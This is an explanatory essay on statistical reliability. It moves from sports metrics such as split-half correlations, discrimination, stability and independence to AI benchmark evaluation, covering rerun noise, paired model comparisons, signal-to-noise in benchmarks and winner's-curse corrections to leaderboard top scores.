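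Carleton later pointed out that a hitter who has passed the stabilization point won't necessarily continue at the same rate. He had found that strikeout rates reached a split-half correlation of 0.7 at 60 plate appearances. When he compared consecutive blocks of 60 for the 264 hitters with at least 300 plate appearances in 2011, the correlations were only about 0.5. Odd and even plate appearances come from the same days, so a hitter's health, sleep and current swing affect both halves, but these can change between one block and the next. Split-half reliability therefore counts some temporary circumstances as skill, and a forecaster should expect a weaker correlation with future performance than it implies.

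Reliability also depends on how widely talent varies in the sample. Pemstein and Dolinar therefore warn against pooling high-scoring seasons with low-scoring ones, because the difference between eras would look like a difference between players.

### Discrimination, stability and independence

A split-half correlation gives one number for one statistic. Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, wanted to compare dozens of statistics, or metrics, and to separate the different ways in which one can be unreliable. They arrange the data in a three-dimensional array of players, seasons and metrics. One cell might hold LeBron James's three-point percentage in 2014. In the simplest version of their model, each value of a metric is a sum:

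value = average + season + player + player-in-season + chance

The season term covers changes that affect every player, such as a new rule. The player term covers what stays the same about a player from year to year. The player-in-season term covers changes that affect one player in one year, such as new teammates or an injury. Chance is the variation that would disappear if the season were infinitely long.

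Discrimination is the share of the differences between players in one season that is not chance:

discrimination = [Var(player) + Var(player-in-season)] / [Var(player) + Var(player-in-season) + Var(chance)]

Stability removes chance and measures how much of the remaining variance belongs to lasting differences between players:

stability = Var(player) / [Var(player) + Var(season) + Var(player-in-season)]

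In the three-point example, skill had a variance of 6.25 squared points and luck 7.68. Suppose 5 of the 6.25 comes from skill differences that persist from year to year, and the league average does not move. Discrimination is then 6.25/13.93 = 0.45 and stability is 5/6.25 = 0.80. The correlation between consecutive seasons would be their product, 5/13.93 = 0.36. An analyst who knows only that correlation cannot tell whether it is low because players took too few shots or because their skill changed.

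Independence is the share of a metric's variance that other metrics cannot predict. Percentages, counts and plus-minus have differently shaped distributions, so Franks and colleagues first convert them all to a normal scale. Let R be the matrix of correlations among the other metrics, and c the list of their correlations with the metric in question. Then

independence = 1 − cᵀR⁻¹c.

The score is 1 minus the R² from a regression of the metric on all the others. A score of 0 means that the metric is redundant, and a score of 1 means that the others contain no information about it.

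To estimate chance without a coin-flip formula, Franks and colleagues use the bootstrap, which makes artificial seasons out of a real one. For each team, they draw games at random from its schedule, allowing repeats, until they have a full season. They then recalculate every player's metrics and repeat the process many times. The variance of a player's metric across the artificial seasons estimates the variance due to chance. Discrimination is 1 minus the ratio of this variance, averaged over players, to the variance between players. The method treats a team's games as interchangeable, so it counts the effect of facing a strong opponent on a given night as chance.

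### Results from basketball and hockey

Franks and colleagues measured how well 70 NBA metrics and 40 NHL metrics distinguish between players within a season and how stable they are across seasons, using data from 2000 onward. Three-point percentage was the least discriminating and least stable of the NBA metrics. More than half of the variation in three-point percentage between players within a season was due to chance, probably because players' true percentages are close together. Its low stability may come partly from teammates, who create more open shots for some shooters than for others. Free-throw percentage also discriminated poorly within a season, but it was very stable across seasons. Free throws are unguarded, and the skill does not fade much with age.

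Rebounds, blocks and assists did well on both discrimination and stability, but largely because they reflect a player's position, which a team choosing between two centers already knows. Rebounds and blocks vary less among centers alone, so they are less discriminating and less stable. Franks and colleagues recommend recalculating both measures for the group the decision concerns.

Season totals discriminated better between players than rates per minute or per game, but they were less stable. Playing time differs greatly between players, which widens the spread of totals, and an injury can cut a player's total in half without changing his rate. Broermann and colleagues also found that totals were less stable in handball. Their metric H-xT, which credits players for moving the ball to places from which a goal is more likely, had a stability of 0.164 as a total and 0.976 per ten minutes of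 offense.

In hockey, plus-minus distinguished poorly between players because teams score so few goals. Analysts had turned to counting shot attempts instead, but they disagreed about whether to include blocked shots. Corsi, which includes them, distinguished between players better and was more stable than Fenwick, which excludes them.

Many of the metrics overlapped. Steals were among the most independent basketball metrics, yet the other 69 could predict about 60% of their variance. In hockey the most independent metric was takeaways, with an independence score of 0.73. Franks and colleagues also looked for principal components, which are weighted combinations of metrics that capture as much of the variance as possible. One component accounted for about three quarters of the variance in five popular measures of a basketball player's overall value, so a fan learns little more from all five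 than from one.

They then tried to improve three-point percentage by shrinking each season's figure toward the player's career average, with more shrinkage when he had taken fewer shots. Both discrimination and stability rose. The gain in discrimination must come from treating small samples differently and from using other seasons' data, because multiplying every player's distance from the average by the same factor would shrink luck and skill equally and leave discrimination unchanged. Some of the gain in stability is automatic, since pulling all of a player's seasons toward one number makes them more alike.

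### Crediting a player and acquiring one

Whether to treat chance as noise depends on the decision the statistic informs. Franks and colleagues distinguish between crediting a player for what happened (attribution) and deciding whether to hire or keep him (acquisition).

The player who shot 42% on 300 three-point attempts made 126, while an average shooter would have made 108. Those 18 extra baskets gave his team 54 points. Voters for a season award can reasonably use that total and credit him with all of it, even if luck or a good passer helped. A rate is more useful to a team thinking of signing him. That team should use the shrunken estimate of 38.7%, or about eight baskets more than average in his next 300 attempts, and consider whether its own passers can find him the same open shots.

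Likewise, the organizer of an AI competition can fairly give the prize to the entry with the highest score, but a company choosing a model for next year's work should discount some of that score.

### Reliable but irrelevant

Franks and colleagues point out that an athlete's birthplace zip code would score perfectly on all three measures. It differs between players, never changes and cannot be predicted from their statistics, but it doesn't measure how well they play. The three measures describe only a metric's internal quality, so Fenwick could predict a hockey team's results better than Corsi even though Corsi is more reliable. Franks and colleagues suggest adding relevance as a fourth measure, perhaps based on how well a metric predicts wins or revenue.

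*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows the same problem in a personality questionnaire for language models. It reports split-half reliabilities of at least 0.927 and correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs. The scales measure how each model describes itself very reliably, but, as the title indicates, the descriptions did not match how the models behaved.

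### The three measures applied to an AI benchmark

In an AI version of the array, models would replace players and benchmarks would replace metrics. Discrimination would be the share of the differences between models' scores that luck does not explain. Evaluators sometimes look only at how widely the scores are spread, which can be misleading. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) used scores from 51 models to rate 12 tests of the spatial reasoning that robots need. Where2Place ranked second on its measure of spread, the Gini coefficient (0.265), and CV-Bench ranked last (0.039). But Where2Place has only 100 questions, compared with 2,638 in CV-Bench, so luck affects its scores more. Subtracting the coin-flip variance gives a discrimination of about 0.94 for Where2Place and 0.98 for CV-Bench, which reverses their order.

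Both values are high because the models range from small to very large. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that closely matched leading models lower a leaderboard's reliability, however well designed the benchmark is. As with NBA centers, the evaluator has to calculate discrimination for the models a buyer is choosing between.

Comparing random halves of the data can help when no formula gives the amount of luck. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text changed a model's accuracy on each question, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the effects measured in random halves of the trials had an average correlation of 0.73 across questions, or 0.84 after the Spearman-Brown correction. The questions affected in one model had almost no relation to those affected in another, and reliability was too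 high for luck to have hidden a strong relationship.

An evaluator would measure a benchmark's independence by checking how well models' scores on other tests predict their scores on it. Navasardyan and Davtyan found that scores on the other 11 tests predicted 73% of the variance in Where2Place scores but only 32% in RealWorldQA scores. When they merged two pairs of near-duplicate tests, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the average ranking. General benchmarks also overlap heavily. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten such benchmarks.

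High independence is not always good, because a benchmark whose scores depend heavily on luck is also hard to predict from other benchmarks. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a benchmark credit for ranking models in the same order as others on the same subject. Such agreement is reassuring to someone checking whether a new mathematics test measures mathematics, but someone deciding whether to pay for a thirteenth test should care more about what it adds to the other twelve.

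Stability over time is harder to apply to AI evaluation. Franks and colleagues follow a player through several seasons, but a released version of a model is fixed. Retesting it can show changes in the testing conditions, such as how answers are marked, but not how the model has developed.

That version's successor is a new competitor, even if it has almost the same name. An evaluator could treat a model family as the player and its versions as the seasons, but the formula would then count every improvement as instability. A benchmark would look perfectly stable if each new version scored the same as the last, although detecting improvement is one of its main purposes.

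A model family's pattern of strengths might persist across generations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis in which Claude models tended to be strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics. An evaluator could test whether such patterns last by subtracting the general rise in scores between generations and checking whether each family stays ahead or behind on the same benchmarks. If it does, an old version's results would help a buyer guess where the new one will be strong before anyone has tested it.

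## Evidence from running AI models repeatedly

A split-half correlation compares a hitter's results on different plate appearances because no plate appearance can be repeated. Even if a machine could repeat every pitch exactly, the hitter would remember the earlier ones. A language model can answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier answers, unless the evaluator supplies them. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta notes that people "cannot completely forget" their previous thoughts, so experiments on them rarely allow true repeats. Wang's data include about 1,000 answers from each model to every question in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

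### Question noise and prediction noise

Let pᵢ be a model's chance of answering question i correctly, and let p be the average of these chances over all questions. If an evaluator picks a question at random and asks it once, the result has the coin-flip variance p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Var(pᵢ) equals the mean of pᵢ² minus p², and the other term equals p minus the mean of pᵢ². Adding them cancels the mean of pᵢ² and leaves p − p². This is a case of the law of total variance.

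Var(pᵢ) is the question variance, which causes question noise, and the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the prediction variance, which causes prediction noise. For a score averaged over N questions and K runs,

variance of the score = [question variance + (prediction variance)/K] / N.

Averaging over runs therefore reduces only prediction noise. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of them and a 30% chance on the rest. The question variance is 0.09 and the prediction variance is 0.15, which add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The standard error is 4.9 points with one run and 3.5 with five, and no number of runs can bring it below 3.0.

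Wang shows that evaluators can estimate prediction noise more precisely by calculating the variance across runs for each question and then averaging than by taking the standard deviation of the runs' total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the question-by-question estimate had about 1/500 of the variance of the estimate from total scores. It was more precise because it used 100 sets of five answers to measure spread instead of only five totals.

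### The score of a single model

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's software checked the programs. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five in 80% of cases.

Most of the uncertainty about performance on new problems therefore came from question noise. For the median model, question variance made up 74% of the variance of a one-run score. Unlimited reruns would remove only the other 26%, narrowing the confidence interval by 14% (√0.74 ≈ 0.86). For the most variable model, they would narrow it by 23%.

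Pooling five runs of 99 problems as if they were 495 independent trials gives the wrong confidence interval for a benchmark score. For new problems, the true variance of the score is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times the pooled figure, where K is the number of runs and ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between problems. With five runs and ρ = 0.74, the true variance is about four times the pooled figure, so the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be. For those 99 problems alone, the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty as luck.

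*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always gives the same answers. Rerunning that model adds no information about whether it is better than another, but a statistical test that treats the reruns as independent will make the evidence look stronger with each one.

When Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems instead of single runs, they could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. They set it to 0.3 for most models, but many coding evaluations use 0.6 to 1.0, so their estimate of prediction noise is probably too low for those settings.

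### Two models on the same questions

Leaderboard readers usually want to know which of two models is better, and for that question noise matters much less. If A and B are the two models' results on the same question,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The advantage of a paired comparison is that a hard question tends to lower both results, which makes their covariance positive and their difference less variable.

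Wang measured this variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, and found a simple rule for models of similar accuracy:

Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p).

The difference between two models' results is thus about as variable as one model's result. If both results have variance v = p(1 − p) and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2v(1 − ρ). This equals v when ρ = 0.5, which is the correlation the rule implies.

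Wang explains the rule with a distribution of question difficulty, Beta(p, 1 − p), in which a model nearly always solves many of the questions and nearly always fails many others. The variance of this distribution is p(1 − p)/2, so question noise and prediction noise each make up half of one model's variance. If two models are equally likely to solve each question, their results share only the question variance, which is half the total, so their correlation is 0.5. Question noise then cancels completely from the difference between their results, and the two models' prediction variances add up to p(1 − p).

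Some question noise remains because real models do not have identical chances of answering each question correctly. On MATH500, the question part of the standard error of a difference was typically less than half the prediction part, so prediction noise typically had more than four times the variance of question noise.

The rule has exceptions. When models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, their results are closer to independent. The simple version of the theory also does not explain why the total stayed close to p(1 − p) in some cases where question noise exceeded prediction noise.

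The table gives Wang's figures for how much an evaluator can gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The figures are for two models that each solve about half of the problems, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many runs | 4 | 8 |
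| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing removes most of the question noise and averaging removes the prediction noise. The data tables published with *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* show this even more clearly for 150 checkpoints (saved versions of models in training) on SWE-bench Verified. A single checkpoint's score had a standard error of 2.2 points, which endless reruns would have reduced only to 1.8. The difference between two checkpoints had a standard error of 1.9 points, which endless reruns could have reduced to 0.22. This is close to the best case for combining the two methods, because checkpoints resemble each other more than rival companies' models do.

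These figures also explain why Zhou and colleagues saw little point in rerunning a benchmark for precision while Wang recommends it. The 14% from Zhou and colleagues applies to one model's score, while Wang's gains apply to differences between models.

A paired analysis can settle whether Claude Opus 5's three-task lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Vals AI list is significant. The sign test ignores every task on which two models had the same result. It counts the tasks that only A solved, a, and those that only B solved, b, and calculates

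z = (a − b)/√(a + b).

A value above about 1.96 counts as significant. Here a − b is 3, so the evidence for Claude Opus 5 is strongest if a is 3 and b is 0. Even that result is as likely by chance as three coin tosses all landing on the same side, which happens a quarter of the time. A lead of three tasks in one run therefore cannot show that one model is better, whichever tasks the models solved.

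### How many runs to average

The best number of runs depends on what a new question costs. Suppose writing and checking a question costs c and running a model on it once costs g. Write q for the question variance and r for the prediction variance. With a fixed budget, N is proportional to 1/(c + Kg), so the evaluator should minimize

(q + r/K)(c + Kg) = qc + rg + qgK + rc/K.

Only the last two terms depend on K, and their sum is smallest at

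K = √(rc/(qg)).

For single scores in Zhou and colleagues' data, r/q was about 0.28, so the best number of runs per question is K = 0.53√(c/g). Five runs are the best choice only if a question costs about 88 times as much as a run, but the exact number of runs matters little. If a question cost ten times that much, using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the best number of runs on the same budget.

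The formula also works for paired comparisons if q and r are the variances of the difference. For the SWE-bench Verified checkpoints, r/q was about 74, so K = 8.6√(c/g). That means about nine runs even if a new question costs no more than a run. An evaluator who has to use an existing benchmark cannot add questions, so reruns are the only way to reduce the noise.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that, as of fall 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, a 30-question mathematics contest, ten times and MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, once. Under the Beta distribution, a model's average score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points after one run and 6.8 after ten, and more runs can never reduce it below 6.5. Ten runs are therefore more useful for comparing two models on AIME25 than for estimating how well either would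 do on next year's contest.

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs. One run is enough to estimate the interval for new questions, but not to estimate how much of the variance is prediction noise, which determines whether more runs would help.

Averaging over many runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. Enough runs will show that the second model is better, but if each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100%. In another example, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while a second model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if a program can check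 the answers and the models can keep trying, the first will eventually solve every problem.

### Where ReasonBENCH puts prediction noise

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, seem to contradict Wang. They tested 12 models, and also ten reasoning strategies with one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as taking a vote among several answers. Each model or strategy made about 30 runs on each of six benchmarks. They then divided the variance of the results on individual questions among several sources:

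| Source | Strategies | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark, system, question and their interactions | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Repeat effect | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Amount of text generated | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Residual | 24.8% | 26.7% |

A "system" in the table is a model or a strategy. Interactions, in which a system did better on some benchmarks or questions than its overall level and their difficulty would predict, were among the largest sources of variance. Repeats explained about 1% of the variance, whereas Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the uncertainty about a difference.

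The two papers measure different things. The repeat effect in ReasonBENCH is a shift in the score of a whole run on one benchmark. When a model solves question 12 but not question 30 in one run, and the reverse in the next, its total stays the same and the repeat effect is zero. Wang counts both changes as prediction noise. ReasonBENCH leaves variance within a problem to future work and has no separate term for it, so nearly all of it falls into the residual.

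Independent answers would produce a small repeat effect. The six benchmarks have 50 to 109 questions each, about 85 on average, so a whole-run shift should account for roughly 1/85 of the variation between reruns, or about 0.3% of the total variance. The reported 0.6% and 1.2% are somewhat higher, so a few conditions may have affected many questions in the same run.

The fairest counterpart to Wang's prediction noise in ReasonBENCH is the residual plus the repeat effect, which together make up 26% to 27% of the variance. This is less than the half that the Beta distribution predicts for a single model on a single benchmark. One reason is that the total variance in ReasonBENCH also includes differences between easy and hard benchmarks and between strong and weak systems, which makes every other share smaller. Wang largely avoids those differences by comparing models of similar accuracy on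 one benchmark. The two papers therefore do not conflict on this point.

ReasonBENCH also shows that prediction noise can change rankings. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs. The better team wins an NBA game less often, about 67% of the time. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, comparing averages of five runs would raise the 77% to about 95%.

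The papers differ on the effect of temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do, Wang found that question noise was larger than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2, and smaller at 0.8. Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7, but they tested only three strategies on three benchmarks, and two of the nine combinations always gave the same score. They suggest that the way providers group requests on their computers could be one cause of the variation. Some strategies also make random choices that the model's temperature does not control.

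Graders can add noise as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one AI agent on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation at the same average score would be at most 4.7 points, reached only if every task were equally hard. Under the Beta distribution, it would be 3.3 points. A language model grades the answers and writes a new list of key points for each task in each run, so both the agent and the grader contribute to the spread. An evaluator could separate the two sources by grading the same set of answers several times.

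### Signal and noise in a benchmark

Companies often choose the training data for a large model by training small models on each dataset and comparing their scores, hoping that the order will hold for large models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied which benchmarks are reliable enough for this, using 30 benchmarks and several hundred models (375 according to the abstract, 465 according to the introduction).

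Signal here is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained with similar computing power, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise resembles discrimination in sports metrics, but it has no upper limit and tends to rise as more models are compared, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens.

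Developers save checkpoints anyway, so using them to estimate noise takes little extra compute. To test whether these estimates were good enough, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, changing only the random starting values or the order of the training data. Benchmarks that were noisy from one checkpoint to the next were also noisy between these models, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

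Their main test used 25 training datasets. For each pair, they checked whether the two datasets ranked in the same order with small models as with models of a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that did. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, explaining 63% of its variance. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors.

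Three repairs helped:

- **Dropping noisy subtasks.** MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, covers 57 subjects. The 16 with the best ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole test. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a model, six subtasks gave a gain of 5 points.
- **Averaging checkpoints.** Using the average score of the last few checkpoints, for both small and large models, raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.
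- **Scoring probabilities.** Bits-per-byte measures how improbable the model finds the text of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. On Minerva MATH it raised decision accuracy from 51%, about the same as tossing a coin, to 90%. It improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks.

Bits-per-byte helped most on tasks where small models solve almost nothing, because the probability they assign to the right answer is already rising while their accuracy is still near zero. But bits-per-byte measures something slightly different from accuracy, since a model may assign a fairly high probability to a correct solution and still be unable to produce it.

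In these tests, the small and large models answered the same questions, so question noise could not lower decision accuracy. The 16 MMLU subjects may be excellent for predicting MMLU scores but less good for measuring knowledge in general.

### What repeated runs cannot detect

After 30 runs, the median confidence interval for models in ReasonBENCH was less than 2 points wide, but it applies only to reruns of the same questions. For a model that averages 50% on a benchmark of 100 questions, the Beta distribution gives an interval about 14 points wide for new questions, even after unlimited reruns.

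Changing the kind of question can affect a model's score even more. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four models the same reading test in several languages and had each model answer every question five times. In a typical language, the standard deviation of a model's score was 0.4 to 0.8 points across reruns and 0.6 to 1.2 points across resamples of the questions. Across languages, it was 5 to 12 points, so a precise score in English would be a poor guide to the same model's score in Hindi.

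Reruns also repeat any systematic error. Jo and Wilson point out that benchmark makers usually write each question in a single way, so any effect of the wording is the same in every run. In ReasonBENCH, the simplest strategy, which asks for the answer directly, scored 10.6%, with a narrow confidence interval of 10% to 12% that did not reflect problems with the prompts and the software that reads the answers. After Potatmitis and colleagues clarified the prompts and fixed the software, the score rose to 31.3%.

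A wrong answer key can make a benchmark look more reliable. A model that always answers the question correctly gets no credit on any run, so the question adds no prediction noise and looks very hard. A low signal-to-noise ratio is only a weak sign of such errors. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios, but about seven would have been there by chance.

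A question that leaked into a model's training data may raise the model's score without adding noise between runs, because the model gets it right every time. Pairing does not solve this problem, since a leak may help only one of the two models. Zhou and colleagues used LeetCode's newest problems to reduce the risk, but they did not test for leaks, and running each problem five times could not have revealed any.

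## Evidence from resampled leaderboards: how far a top score should be discounted

Even if a benchmark had no leaked questions and a perfect answer key, the top score would still tend to overstate the model's ability. Any one model's score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but models that had good luck are more likely to rank first. This form of regression to the mean is called the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the winning company was often the one that had most overestimated the amount of oil.

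### The size of the excess

If ten models have the same true skill and luck is independent and normally distributed, the winner's score will be on average 1.54 standard errors too high. This figure grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.56 for two to 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

Luck on a benchmark is not independent, because the models answer the same questions. Split each model's luck into a part that all models share and a part of its own. If σ is the standard error of one score and ρ the correlation between two models' luck, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the model's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves every score equally, so it cannot affect who wins, and it averages zero. For ten equal models that leaves

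expected excess of the winner = 1.54 × σ × √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of models with similar accuracy, the excess is about 0.7 times as large, or 1.09 standard errors. On 500 tasks with scores near 78%, that is 2.0 points instead of 2.9.

The excess in the winner's score shrinks when one model is clearly better, because luck then rarely changes which model wins. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, worked out the excess for two models with independent luck on 500 tasks. When the true scores were 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the excess was less than 0.01 points.

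### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also create a winner's curse before its model reaches the leaderboard, by testing several variants in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by people's votes. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 in the same period. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

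Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from this practice, but their paper reports about 100 rating points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes for each variant, luck has a standard deviation of about 6 points on Arena's scale, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

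Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a distortion. If the variants' true ratings have variance s² and luck adds variance e², the best of ten will score about 1.54 × √(s² + e²) above the average variant. Luck will account for a share e²/(s² + e²) of that lead, and the rest will be a real improvement from finding a better variant. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points. With 3,000 votes each, luck would cause little of that spread, so nearly all of the gain would be real. LMArena considers it useful to help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that only a few developers seemed to know they could test several variants, whereas LMArena says that the option was open to all and that it had published the policy in March 2024.

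Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, also submitted one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. Those intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can publish only the higher score gains about 6 points on average without improving the model.

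Fresh votes reduce this bias because the luck in them did not influence the developer's choice of variant. If a rating pools old and new votes, the remaining excess is proportional to the share of old votes. In 2025 LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. For a variant chosen on 2,000 votes, pooling those with the new votes would halve the excess, and discarding the old votes would remove it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the current policy, still allows several private variants and labels the winner's score preliminary until it has enough fresh votes after release.

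When a benchmark scores every submission on the same secret questions, a developer who submits many times can learn from the scores which changes happen to suit those questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, describes one defense, the Ladder algorithm. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a threshold with random noise added. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Developers then learn little from small lucky gains, although a score that passes the threshold still partly reflects luck.

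### Re-ranking the models on fewer tasks

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's excess from the leaderboard's own data. Their method, RULER, needs a grid with a row for each task and a column for each entry. For SWE-bench Verified they used results from February 2026, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, each a model in a particular scaffold. Two entries tied for first with 79.2%. The procedure has five steps:

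1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats. Keep all 173 results on a task together, so that a hard task is hard for everyone.
2. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry that now ranks first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones. Do the same at every other rank.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences at each rank.
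5. Multiply the averages by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck is smaller with 500 tasks than with 268.

In each redrawn leaderboard, the score on all 500 tasks serves as true skill, and because that score is known exactly, the analyst can calculate the winner's excess directly. For first place, the excess was 1.12 points after rescaling. The two leaders had tied, so Xu and colleagues lowered both scores by 0.90 points, the average of the adjustments for first and second place, to 78.3%.

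An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. An entry that was lucky on the original tasks would then start every redrawn leaderboard with a lead that is counted as skill. The order would change too little, so the estimated excess would be too small. Drawing fewer tasks makes the luck of the redraw larger relative to these leads. Xu and colleagues proved that their correction removes the main part of the bias as the benchmark grows, if the number of tasks drawn grows more slowly than the total. The proof assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal skill, with gaps between the groups.

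The theory does not determine how many tasks to draw. Xu and colleagues chose a default of N^0.9 in advance, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark. With N^0.4, or 12 tasks, the adjustment for first place would have been 1.91 points. On each benchmark, N^0.9 gave the smallest adjustment of the six settings they tried.

### Rank probabilities and tiers

The same 5,000 leaderboards show how secure each rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also calculated an interval covering the middle 80% of each entry's ranks, which runs from 1 to 6 for both leaders.

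Each tier is formed by going down the table and adding entries as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, whose intervals all include rank 6. With 99% intervals, it would have 29. Entries in the same tier may still differ in skill, but 500 tasks are too few to put them in order. Huang could not separate any of the top ten when he made his test stricter by requiring the intervals for all 45 pairs to hold at once.

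During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.90-point adjustment. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, because the previous record was probably inflated too, and part of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. A paired comparison of the new and previous top entries would be a better test of any one record.

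The table shows six of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues analyzed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | After adjustment | Entries in top tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
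| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above 1 point on seven. Twelve benchmarks had more than one entry in the top tier. The largest adjustments were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the adjustment takes about four times as many tasks, so Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce it to half a point.

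Harder benchmarks often have fewer tasks, which inflates the top score further. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has 642 tasks and a separate "Hard" list of 51. If ten models each had a true score of 50% on the hard list, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' results, the winner would score about 7.6 points too high.

### Two tests of the correction

Xu and colleagues first tested RULER by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves. They ranked the entries on one half and scored the winner on the other. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the average difference between the winner's two scores was 2.38 points, which RULER's correction reduced to 0.73. The difference fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.8 to 3.2 on LiveBench's instruction-following test. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, RULER subtracted 1.6 points too much.

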